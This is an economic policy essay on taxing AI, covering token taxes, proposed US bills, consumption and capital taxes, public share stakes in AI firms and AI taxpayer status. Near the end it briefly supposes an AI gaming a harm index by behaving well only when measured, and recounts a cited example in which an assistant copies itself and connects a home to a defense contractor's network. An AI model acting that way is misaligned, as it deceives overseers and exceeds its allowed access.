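Suppose the insurer's $30,000 AI service uses 3 billion tokens a year at $10 per million. A charge of $1 per million tokens and a 10 percent tax would each cost $3,000. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of AI of a given capability falls by 38.5 percent a year, while Korinek and McKelvey estimate 94 percent. The next table shows what happens at each rate if the insurer keeps using the same number of tokens.

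| | Price per million tokens | Insurer's bill before tax | Fixed charge | Fixed charge as share of bill | 10 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | $30,000 | $3,000 | 10% | $3,000 |
| Slower fall, after 1 year | $6.15 | $18,450 | $3,000 | 16% | $1,845 |
| Slower fall, after 2 years | $3.78 | $11,347 | $3,000 | 26% | $1,135 |
| Faster fall, after 1 year | $0.60 | $1,800 | $3,000 | 167% | $180 |
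| Faster fall, after 2 years | $0.036 | $108 | $3,000 | 2,778% | $11 |

Revenue from the fixed charge holds up until the charge makes up so much of the price that customers stop buying. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that token prices fall roughly 200-fold a year. It concludes that a fixed tax would become confiscatory, and that revenue would collapse if the government lowered the tax along with prices. The table shows that this is a problem even when prices fall much more slowly.

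The percentage tax takes a fixed share of the bill, so its revenue depends on total spending. If the insurer spends its savings on more AI, the government loses nothing. So far spending has grown despite falling prices, as Korinek and McKelvey's figures for AI GDP in current dollars showed.

A percentage tax is the better design, because a fixed charge also distorts the choice between models. The charge adds 4 percent to the price of a powerful model that costs $25 per million tokens and 1,000 percent to the price of a small one that costs 10 cents. It also gives developers a reason to make each token longer. Developers decide how their software divides text into tokens, so one that fitted twice as much text into each token would halve its tax for the same work.

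### Who would check the count?

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for a machine learning conference, makes the most detailed case for a token tax. Under its proposal, AI companies would pay a percentage of what they bill for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also collect some.

Their auditing scheme relies on the cloud companies that run most models:

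1. The cloud company compares the number of tokens that the developer reports with its own logs, without access to the inside of the model.
2. If it can't confirm the number, it charges a "norm" amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway does something similar with oil, which it taxes at an official price.
3. If that fails too, auditors get access to the process by which the model generates its output.

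Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps don't work yet. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way, a developer can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and many models produce "reasoning" tokens that nobody outside the company sees. For now, auditors would need the third step, which developers would probably resist because it exposes trade secrets. A developer such as Google that owns its data centers would also be checking its own reports.

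But officials hardly need a token count to collect a percentage tax, because they can look at invoices. A developer that leaves tokens off its customers' invoices doesn't get paid for them. The count matters mainly when the AI has no separate price, for instance when a software company includes an AI assistant in an office subscription or a search engine pays for its AI answers with advertising.

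Irwin and colleagues regard models that companies run themselves as a core problem. The insurer with its own servers and a freely available model buys no tokens, so it gets no invoice and no cloud company logs its use. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international registry of advanced chips and on hardware that can report how its owner uses it. These measures would be an intrusive way to collect a sales tax. They may also be unnecessary, because the proposal exempts business use and the insurer would owe nothing whether it rented its AI or ran its own.

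A tax that includes businesses does leave a gap, but how many would use it depends on the rate. Faivre and Cen expect that companies that use AI only as a tool won't build their own to avoid a low tax. At 3 percent, the insurer could save $900 a year on its $30,000 service by running a model itself, which wouldn't pay for an afternoon of an engineer's time each month. At 50 percent, it could save $15,000, and large firms with hundreds of such services would start buying servers.

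### The Casar bill

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on August 6. It would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their revenue from AI, whichever tax is higher. The rates would start at 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said using two measures would keep companies from "gaming the system" by redefining the token.

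The token tax would seldom apply at these rates. A developer that sells $30,000 worth of tokens for $30,000 would owe $600 based on token value and $900 based on revenue, so it would pay $900. The tax on token value is higher only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be for a company that gives away a chatbot. The bill is therefore mostly a 3 percent tax on AI sales. That rate is within the range of 1 to 3.7 percent that Costinot and Werning calculated for robots. The $900 is far below the $25,300 in tax on the claims handler's job.

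The rates rise with unemployment. According to a bill-tracking service's summary, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the starting rates apply as long as U-4 is no higher than 5 percent. U-4 counts unemployed people plus those who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none. With this trigger, officials don't have to decide who lost a job to AI, but recessions with other causes can also raise the rates. A repeat of the pandemic, which pushed unemployment above 14 percent in April 2020, would raise the tax on AI. A claims handler who took a worse job paying $85,000 would not affect the tax, because U-4 doesn't count people who have jobs.

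Casar's bill still partly faces the problem of defining displacement. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) owes the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The insurer with its own servers would therefore have an incentive to say that its claims handlers left for reasons unrelated to the model.

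The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would award grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits for jobs in areas such as child care, health and housing. PRIA lists conditions for those jobs, including at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

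The fund would start small. Korinek and McKelvey value US AI services in 2025 at $164.4 billion. If that value grew by another 145 percent in 2026, to about $400 billion, a 3 percent tax on all of it would raise at most $12 billion, less than 1 percent of what payroll taxes raise. At $100,000 per job, including benefits, $12 billion would pay for 120,000 jobs, whereas a one-percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate puts about 1.7 million people out of work.

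### The Kelly bill

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24. His announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), describes the AI Horizon Fund, a trust fund for workers, job seekers and communities. Roll Call reports that the largest technology companies would pay for it through three taxes, on digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' excess profits. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, to be repaid over time. Kelly would use the money to fund paid training in jobs that depend on human judgment and relationships, support small businesses, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of lost wages for 26 weeks.

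Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill taxes AI use by units of "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data. Plain English text takes about one byte per character, so a unit holds roughly 1,700 words. A two-megabyte picture would be 200 units, and saving it as a smaller file would cut the tax. An AI agent that reads a thick claims file, reasons about it for ten minutes and answers "approve" has generated seven bytes. The measure is easy to audit but barely reflects either the amount of computing or the work that AI replaces.

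The leaders of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers support Senator Mark Kelly's bill, according to his *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). But the bill had no cosponsors the day after he introduced it. Casar's bill went to two House committees and had three cosponsors by late August, all Democrats. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

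The idea has some appeal outside the Democratic Party. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" (CPA Practice Advisor, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*), and the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo wrote that the company would be willing to pay a 10 percent token tax. A tax bill is also easier to pass than most AI legislation, because the Senate can approve it by a simple majority through the budget process known as reconciliation.

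### What the critics say

ITIF argues that a compute tax would slow productivity and hurt small firms most. Albrecht calls it a bad tax whatever the rate, because it falls on an input and on capital. He sees a case for a subsidy instead, since companies that make or use a new technology can't capture all of its benefits, but he doubts anyone could calculate the right amount.

Data centers also impose costs on others. Faivre and Cen cite an Ohio utility that told households to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of data centers. Ohio responded by requiring large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A charge like that addresses the problem much more directly than a tax on tokens would.

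The harm to productivity depends on the rate. If purchases of AI fall by 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in price, a 3 percent tax on $400 billion of AI services wastes about $180 million and raises nearly $12 billion, which is a low cost compared with other taxes. Albrecht's stronger argument is that the base is too narrow to raise substantial revenue at a reasonable rate. To replace half of payroll tax revenue, the rate would have to be 225 percent even if purchases of AI did not fall. Korinek himself, whom Albrecht quotes, said a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money".

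ITIF also warns that investment would go abroad, likely to Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. This is a serious objection to an American tax on chips or electricity, which a developer can escape by building in another country. The objection is weaker against a tax on sales to American customers if foreign sellers have to pay it too, as they do with VAT in the European Union. Smaller countries risk retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and they recommend that several countries adopt a token tax together.

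Finally, ITIF objects that mass unemployment is very unlikely, since by its estimate at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation. Casar's sliding rate is a reasonable answer because, if ITIF is right, the tax stays near 3 percent and does little harm.

Gordon and Patel raise the most basic difficulty, which is that slowing AI conflicts with raising money. A tax high enough to make companies use much less AI shrinks its own base, while one that brings in steady revenue won't slow AI down. Casar replies that his tax would grow with unemployment, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. But AI sales can also boom while everyone keeps their jobs, and the insurer's gain from replacing its staff shows up in its profit, not in its vendor's sales. Raising the corporate tax rate wouldn't require defining a token, and if profits stayed the same, an increase of one percentage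 point would bring in about $19 billion a year, more than the Casar tax would at its starting rates.

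## If AI is capital, should the state tax profits, tax spending or own shares?

Congress could keep treating AI as capital and still collect more from it, without a special tax on chips or tokens. It could tax the return on all capital more heavily, tax what people spend, or take shares in AI companies. These options would matter most if wages shrank as a tax base, and they differ in who ultimately pays.

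### Does a tax on capital hurt workers?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that this was mostly wrong about the past but that AI will probably make it true. Until now, extra capital has made labor more valuable. As hammers became plentiful, their owners earned less on each one and the people who could swing them earned more, because each person can use only so many hammers. If robots can swing the hammers, this no longer happens, and nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the machines.

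Ownership is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient (0 means everyone has the same, 1 means one person has everything) at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock. They conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They admit that the tax would discourage saving, and that lower saving would slow growth more than it does today because growth would come from building more machines.

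Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a tax on the return to capital would hurt the people it was meant to help. Suppose savers won't invest for less than 8 percent a year. Under a 20 percent tax on the return, a machine has to earn 10 percent before tax, so firms don't build machines that would earn 8 or 9 percent. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce less and earn less. By a rough calculation, a tax that raises the cost of using capital by 5 percent lowers wages by about 3 percent if capital gets 40 percent of income, and by nearly 12 percent if it gets 70 percent.

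The two sides disagree about how far capital will substitute for labor. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which machines can do everything, so there are hardly any wages left for a tax to reduce. Albrecht expects at least a long transition in which machines replace people in many tasks but not all. Capital's share of income might then reach 70 or 80 percent and stop, because AI equipment goes out of date so quickly. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, it has to earn 33 percent a year to be worth buying. Labor's share could fall to zero while people still earned something only if equipment kept earning that much however much of it already existed.

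As Albrecht points out, substitution alone doesn't determine who bears the tax. That also depends on how much less people save when the after-tax return falls. His argument assumes that they stop adding to their savings below a certain return, but real savers probably respond less than that. Owners would also bear much of a new tax for some years, because they can't undo their investment in the machines they already have.

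Albrecht mainly considers wages, whereas Trammell and Patel want to redistribute the revenue. Under his assumptions, workers lose slightly more in wages than the government collects from the tax, so giving them all the revenue would not fully compensate them. But a claims handler who has permanently lost her job has no wage to lose and would gain from an equal payment to everyone. Albrecht therefore has the better argument as long as most people live on wages, but it weakens as fewer do.

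### Why tax spending instead?

In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would not distort saving in a fully automated economy if the government paid out the proceeds equally. Korinek and Lockwood would make a consumption tax the main source of revenue as labor's share declines. They prove that a constant consumption tax at rate *c* has the same effect as a tax at rate *c* / (1 + *c*) on wages and on the capital people own when the tax begins. A 20 percent consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 16.7 percent tax on those wages and that capital.

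Suppose a woman has $100,000 in wages and $20,000 in existing savings. She invests all of it for a year at 8 percent and then spends it.

| | 20% tax on spending | 16.7% tax on wages and existing savings |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and savings | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Tax at the start | 0 | $20,000 |
| Value after a year | $129,600 | $108,000 |
| Tax when she spends it | $21,600 | 0 |
| What she can buy | $108,000 | $108,000 |

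The government also comes out even, because $20,000 invested at 8 percent grows to $21,600. She earns the full 8 percent for waiting under either tax, whereas a yearly tax of 16.7 percent on her investment income would cut her return to 6.7 percent. Albrecht's objection therefore does not apply to a consumption tax, which takes part of the wealth people already have but does not reduce the return on new saving.

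Consumption tax revenue also depends much less on who receives the money. Suppose insurance is exempt from the tax, as it is under most value-added taxes. If the claims handler spends her take-home pay of $82,350, she pays a sixth of it, $13,725, in consumption tax. If AI replaces her, and customers save $77,650 on premiums and spend it, they pay about $12,900. The government loses 6 percent of this consumption tax, compared with 84 percent of the federal taxes on her job and the profits that follow from it.

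Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all US taxes. Such a high rate would encourage people to evade the tax or to do more for themselves at home. If those problems kept the rate too low, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best way to redistribute.

The tax on existing wealth is efficient because nobody can go back and save less, but it can also be unfair. A retiree with $300,000 in savings, on which she has already paid income tax, could buy only $250,000 worth of goods after a 20 percent consumption tax took effect. Low-income households would also pay a larger share of their income than rich ones, because they spend a larger share of it. Equal payments to everyone would solve that problem. A household that spends $36,000 pays $6,000 of it in tax, so a $10,000 payment would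 leave it $4,000 better off.

Trammell and Patel object instead that a flat tax on spending doesn't spread ownership. A billionaire who reinvests everything pays nothing until she or her heirs spend the money. Delay doesn't help them if the rate stays constant, but they can wait if they expect a later government to cut it. Even at a constant rate, the tax does little about the influence that comes with a large fortune, and that influence is one of Trammell and Patel's reasons for taxing capital directly.

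Matthew Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes but thinks the change would be fairly small. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and US tax breaks for retirement saving make the income tax work like a consumption tax for most households. He worries more about people who lose their careers. Korinek and Lockwood's model gives everyone the same payment, and Weinzierl doubts that a universal basic income would be enough. He suggests subsidizing work instead, including work that people find meaningful but pays little today. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as social contact or political stability.

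Weinzierl also thinks a tax on capital owners may be worth some lost investment because it makes the economic system more legitimate to the public. He doesn't try to measure legitimacy, which is hard to do, but his point is a fair objection to a model in which people care only about how much they work and consume.

### How can a government tax only the rent?

Albrecht's argument doesn't apply to economic rent, because a company earning more than the normal return will keep investing even if the government takes part of the excess.

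The US corporate tax comes close to a tax on rent when a firm can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, but letting it deduct interest as well subsidizes borrowing. Suppose a firm borrows $10 million at 8 percent to buy chips that bring in $10.8 million a year later and are then worthless. The firm saves $2.1 million in tax when it buys the chips. A year later, it deducts $800,000 of interest and owes $2.1 million. The government has in effect made an interest-free loan, worth $168,000 to the firm by the end of the year. Congress could end the interest deduction for equipment that firms expense and raise the tax rate, which would collect more from very profitable AI companies without taxing a chip purchase that only breaks even.

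A government that keeps slower depreciation can get a similar result by letting companies deduct a normal return on what they have invested. With an 8 percent allowance, a company with $10 billion invested and $3 billion in profit would owe tax on $2.2 billion. Korinek and Lockwood also mention windfall profits taxes, which start when a company's return passes a set level.

Rent is hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose ten AI start-ups each spend $1 billion, nine fail, and the tenth is worth $10.8 billion a year later. Together, the investors in all ten made only 8 percent, although the winner, viewed alone, seems to have earned an enormous rent. If the government took half of the winner's gain and gave nothing to the losers, the investors as a group would lose 41 percent, and few would invest again.

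Some rents are easier to identify. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, satellite orbital slots, rare earth deposits and some unique datasets, which companies can't easily produce more of. They would also tax chipmakers' monopoly profits, which is different from taxing chips. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so even taxing that income at 100 percent would raise far less than the quarter of US output that governments now collect.

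### What limits profit taxes across borders?

A tax on rent may not stop a company from investing, but it can change where the company reports its profit. An AI developer's rent comes largely from its model weights, and the developer can assign ownership of them to a subsidiary in almost any country.

Physical capital may also become easier to move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment into the other. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. At a return of 100 percent, which they think possible in an economy of robot factories, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need a skilled workforce nearby, so a small tax haven could attract enough of them to outgrow the countries trying to pressure it.

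International agreements can limit this competition. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. If a company pays 5 percent in one country, its home country can collect the other 10 percent, and if it doesn't, other countries can. In January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt American groups from those two rules, since the United States has minimum taxes of its own. The exemption covers most of the largest AI companies, although a country can still charge them 15 percent on the profits they earn within its borders.

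The minimum tax also exempts a return on payroll and tangible assets. That return will eventually be 5 percent of their cost, so a company with a $10 billion data center could earn $500 million there without owing the minimum tax. The exemption spares part of the normal return, but it also lets countries keep competing for data centers.

A consumption tax largely avoids the problem of profit shifting, because a company can move its model weights to Ireland much more easily than it can move its customers there.

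### Taxes that companies pay in shares

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay by issuing new shares to the public. A developer that loses money owes no income tax but can still issue shares. The tax would also fall on foreign shareholders and on profits the company earns abroad, since shares in the parent company include a stake in everything it owns.

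The proposal doesn't set a rate, but it would keep the public's stake below a controlling one. A public fund would normally keep the shares, because selling them would give up the votes. If a company has many other businesses, the government could take shares in a separate AI subsidiary. The company might then shift value out of the subsidiary, with no outside shareholders to object.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026 with S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. The definition of AI business covers data centers, chips for them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training became more efficient. Companies that also have other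 businesses would have 90 days to split them off. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and education.

A government already has something like a stake in every profitable company. It takes $21 in corporate tax from each $100 of fully taxable profit. If it also owned half the shares, it would be entitled to half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50.

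### What would half of Anthropic pay?

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, November 19, 2026, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Johana Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives the lower figure of $1.3 trillion at almost the same share price. The two articles probably count different shares. For instance, only one may include stock that employees have yet to receive. The bill would tax the employees' stock too, but only when they received it.

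At the higher value there are about 18 billion shares, so Anthropic would have to issue another 18 billion to the fund without payment. If the company's total value stayed the same, the value of each share would fall to about $48.59. The table shows the yearly income from a 5 percent payout, before running costs, in total and per person for about 342 million US residents. It includes a 10 percent stake as an example of the smaller kind of holding that Bearer-Friend and Polcz have in mind.

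| Company's value | Fund's stake | Value of stake | Yearly payout | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75 trillion | 50% | $875 billion | $43.75 billion | $128 |
| $1.75 trillion | 10% | $175 billion | $8.75 billion | $26 |
| $1.3 trillion | 50% | $650 billion | $32.5 billion | $95 |
| $1.3 trillion | 10% | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | $19 |

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that shares in all the companies would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. These payments would total $350 billion a year, enough to replace about a fifth of payroll tax revenue.

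It is unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout can force the fund to sell shares. If the fund relied on dividends, Anthropic would have to pay its private shareholders as much as it paid the fund, for a total of $87.5 billion a year at the higher value. The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was only $16.3 billion. Its market value reflects profits that investors expect many years from now. Until those profits arrived, the fund would have to sell shares anyway or, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest, borrow against them.

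### Dilution, falling prices and conflicts of interest

Issuing 18 billion free shares takes half the company from its existing owners. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect those owners to sue on the grounds that the government is seizing property without paying for it. A one-time tax on existing companies does little harm to investment if nobody expected it and everybody believes it won't be repeated.

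The Sanders bill doesn't meet that condition, because it would also tax every later share issue. If Anthropic sold $10 billion of new shares to build a data center, it would have to give the fund another $10 billion worth. Its existing private owners would gain only if the data center was worth at least twice what it cost. Anthropic could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, but a young company with neither profits nor good credit could not. A start-up would also have to give the fund a half stake when its sales passed $200 million, so it would have a strong reason to keep sales just below that or to start in another country. Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square predict that companies would move abroad. The bill would treat many companies that moved their headquarters as still American, but it could do little about a company that began in Singapore.

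If AI companies lost value, anyone relying on the payout would bear part of the loss, because the payout depends on the share price. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, and Sanders's office says the companies would bear the loss instead of the government. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and fell almost 13 percent by the close. A half stake in the company would have lost about $129 billion in those few hours. The bill softens such swings by averaging month-end values over the year, but that would help little in a crash lasting several years.

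The bill has rules on personal conflicts of interest. The seven commissioners who run the fund could not own shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years and could not join one for five years after leaving. They would also have to publish their votes. The government's own conflict is harder to remove, because the government would regulate the companies, buy from them and depend on their share price. A safety rule that cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent would cost the fund $87.5 billion and reduce the yearly payout by about $4.4 billion. The bill would also let the fund's representatives on company boards put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, which would probably lower the payout too. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept a lower return in exchange for public influence, but a government that counted on shares to replace payroll tax could not accept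 one as easily.

Mollenkamp (2026) writes in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill is unlikely to become law under Republican control.

### Buying shares and windfall clauses

A government could instead buy shares for a sovereign wealth fund, which avoids dilution and lawsuits but means paying for the shares. A 10 percent stake in Anthropic would cost $175 billion. If the Treasury borrowed that at 4.5 percent, it would pay about $7.9 billion a year in interest, nearly all of the $8.75 billion payout. Korinek and Lockwood's better argument for such a fund is that it works as insurance. If AI replaces a lot of labor, wage taxes bring in less but the shares should be worth more. If AI disappoints, the shares do badly but people keep working and paying tax. A fund that held shares in many companies would provide this protection more reliably than one that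 had to pick the winning AI developer.

A windfall clause is a company's voluntary promise to share its profits if they become exceptionally large. For example, a developer might promise to give away a fifth of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion. No company has come close to earning that much, so the promise costs almost nothing today and investors have little reason to object. But this also means a government can't budget for the revenue, and a company may drop the promise once it starts to look expensive. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent, but abandoned the cap when it reorganized in 2025.

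## Could an AI system be a taxpayer in its own right?

All the taxes discussed so far are levied on a human being or a company. Some legal scholars would tax the AI system itself, and a few economists have calculated what an AI that owned a great deal of capital should pay. Either idea would require changes to the law.

### Why no AI owes income tax today

An AI system owes no US income tax because it is neither an individual nor a separate business entity, the tax scholar Assaf Harpaz explains in an abstract on TaxProf Blog (*Harpaz Presents Artificial Intelligence And Taxpayer Entity At Case Western*). The tax authorities attribute the income it generates to its owner or user.

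Suppose a programmer sets up an AI agent that finds small jobs on an online marketplace, does them and earns $40,000 a year after costs. She owes income tax on the $40,000 even if she never looks at the work and leaves the money in an account that only the agent uses. Because the business is hers, she probably also owes about $5,650 in self-employment tax, the equivalent of payroll tax for people who work for themselves. If she instead runs the agent through a corporation, the corporation owes $8,400 in income tax and nobody owes self-employment tax.

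In 1984 a Volkswagen plant in Pennsylvania announced that it would replace hundreds of workers with robots, and a member of the public proposed that the robots pay federal income tax. The Treasury replied that inanimate objects don't file returns, and that robots already pay tax "figuratively and literally" because workers and owners owe tax on what they earn. Eyal (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, takes the story from a forthcoming article by Harpaz, who thinks the legal answer still holds although the economy has changed greatly since.

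Harpaz nevertheless thinks making AI systems taxpayers is impractical any time soon. Congress would have to decide which systems qualified and which tax rules applied to them, and people would ultimately bear the tax. People ultimately bear corporate tax too, so that last point can't be decisive. Governments tax corporations partly because it is easier to collect from one company than from a million shareholders. A tax on AI systems would need a similar practical advantage.

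### Moral status, personhood, liability and tax

People who argue about "AI personhood" often mean different things by the term. Something has moral status if it can be wronged for its own sake. A legal person can own property and make contracts. Liability means having to compensate others for harm, and a taxpayer is whoever the law requires to pay a tax. The four often go together, but none guarantees the others.

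| | Moral status | Legal person | Can be liable for harm | Owes income tax itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby who inherits shares | Yes | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Business corporation | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Partnership | No | Yes, in most US states | Yes | No, its partners do |
| Traditional trust | No | No, its trustee acts for it | Through its trustee | Yes, on income it keeps |
| Chimpanzee | Many people think so | No | No | No |
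| AI system | Disputed | No | No | No |

The corporation is the best comparison for AI because nobody thinks corporations have feelings. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish "fictional" persons such as corporations, which the law creates, from "natural" persons such as humans, whose rights rest on facts about their nature. They find that every legal system that has ruled on the matter classifies AI as an object, not a person of either kind. A legislature could make AI systems fictional persons in order to tax them, without deciding whether AI can suffer.

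The law could also grant an AI system legal powers one at a time. According to *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025), US corporations in the nineteenth century could own land and make contracts, but at various points they could not commit crimes, owe damages for negligence or own other corporations. Corporations were legal persons for more than a century before Congress imposed a lasting tax on their income in 1909.

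Moral arguments haven't worked well as a route to legal personhood. Lawyers for two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, argued in New York courts in the 2010s that the animals were self-aware and should count as persons with a right to be free. Ehrett (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that an appeals court rejected this argument because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. An AI system might do better on that test, since it can at least read a contract or fill in a tax return, but it has no money of its own to meet an obligation.

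### When there is nobody to tax

David Elkins and Mirit Eyal argue that Congress should make AI systems taxpayers in three situations where officials can't attribute the income to an owner. Officials may lack the information to trace the owner, nobody may have access to the assets the AI controls, or it may be unclear who will benefit from them. Elkins and Eyal would base the rules on those for trusts and corporations.

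For example, suppose a programmer gives an AI agent some cryptocurrency and tells it to earn more by trading and selling its services. The money is to go in 2045 to whoever has done the most to cure malaria. She then destroys her copy of the password, so she can no longer reach the money, and nobody yet knows who will receive it.

Trust law already deals with part of this problem. If nobody knows who will receive a trust's income, the trustee pays tax on it in the meantime. Because the IRS can't tax a pet, it taxes a pet's trust on all of the trust's income. *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford 2026) argues that US law most likely also allows a trust to maintain an AI companion forever. If so, an owner could provide for an AI system after her death, and the trust would owe the tax without the AI becoming a legal person.

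The programmer's agent has no trustee, so its case for taxpayer status is stronger. But even if the agent had a taxpayer number, the IRS still wouldn't have its password. The IRS would have more success collecting from the companies that deal with the agent. US businesses already have to withhold 24 percent of many payments if the recipient doesn't supply a taxpayer number. If Congress extended this rule to payments to AI systems with no known owner, an insurer that paid the agent $100,000 would send $24,000 of it to the IRS. Taxpayer status would then mainly be useful for working out how much of that money to refund.

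### Europe's electronic persons

In a February 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". An earlier draft by Mady Delvaux, a member of the Parliament, had also suggested considering a tax on robots' work, but the final resolution left that out.

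The Parliament was interested in liability, not in revenue or rights for robots. Ehrett objects that it is unclear how a robot could be held responsible. A robot could pay compensation without having feelings, but it would need money, and the resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Many technologists opposed giving robots legal personality, and the Commission never proposed a law to do so. In 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and called for clarification that AI systems have no legal personality.

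### A tax rate that depends on harm

Avi-Yonah and colleagues want to use AI personhood to reduce harm. Their proposal covers "autonomous" AI, meaning systems that learn from their own experience in ways that neither their programmers nor their owners can dictate, replicate or predict. They count ChatGPT as an example.

Under the proposal, the owner is liable for everything the AI does, whether or not the owner was negligent, unless it puts the AI in a separate company with no other assets, as most owners presumably would. The AI, not the company that holds it, becomes the legal person and owes tax on its own income, at a rate that rises with its score on a harm index. The owner measures the harm, for example by the share of answers that contain false statements or the amount of copyrighted work the AI uses, and the IRS audits the result.

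Avi-Yonah and colleagues prefer this to lawsuits because few victims can afford to sue an AI company, and a case can take years. Google's legal dispute with authors over scanning books lasted a decade, by which time its search engine dominated the market. They argue that an ordinary corporate tax wouldn't work either, because a company like Apple earns most of its profit from sources other than AI.

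Suppose the tax rate runs from 15 percent for the safest systems to 35 percent for the most harmful. An AI that earns $10 million a year would owe $1.5 million with the best score and $3.5 million with the worst, so its owner would spend up to $2 million a year to improve its score from worst to best. That is far too little if the AI does $50 million of harm a year, and too much if it does $100,000. The incentive grows with the AI's profit, even when the harm stays the same. A system that loses money would owe nothing, no matter how much harm it did. A fixed charge for each harmful act would avoid this problem, but officials would have to decide how much to charge for harms such as a false accusation.

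In an interview with Michigan Law, Avi-Yonah describes a version that applies to the AI directly. The AI gets its own bank account and an instruction to maximize the balance by all lawful means. A worse score means more tax, so the AI has a reason to avoid harm. At the rates above, the AI would keep $8.5 million with the best score and $6.5 million with the worst.

The AI would have the same reason to learn how the scoring works and behave well only when measured. Avi-Yonah is most worried about who would set the scores. He would prefer an outside agency to the IRS, because setting them would give the IRS a lot of power over tax rates, which Congress normally sets. He models the index on the environmental and social ratings that investors use, but agencies often rate the same company very differently. A company whose tax depended on the choice of agency would probably go to court.

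Even a perfect harm tax wouldn't replace lost payroll tax. Avi-Yonah and colleagues say the tax would ideally raise nothing, because it would have eliminated the harm.

### A corporation run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts with the problem of identifying which AI did something. In its example, an AI assistant offers to speed up a homeowner's internet connection, and she agrees. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult a mapping service and other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the systems has connected her house to a defense contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can say how many separate agents there were.

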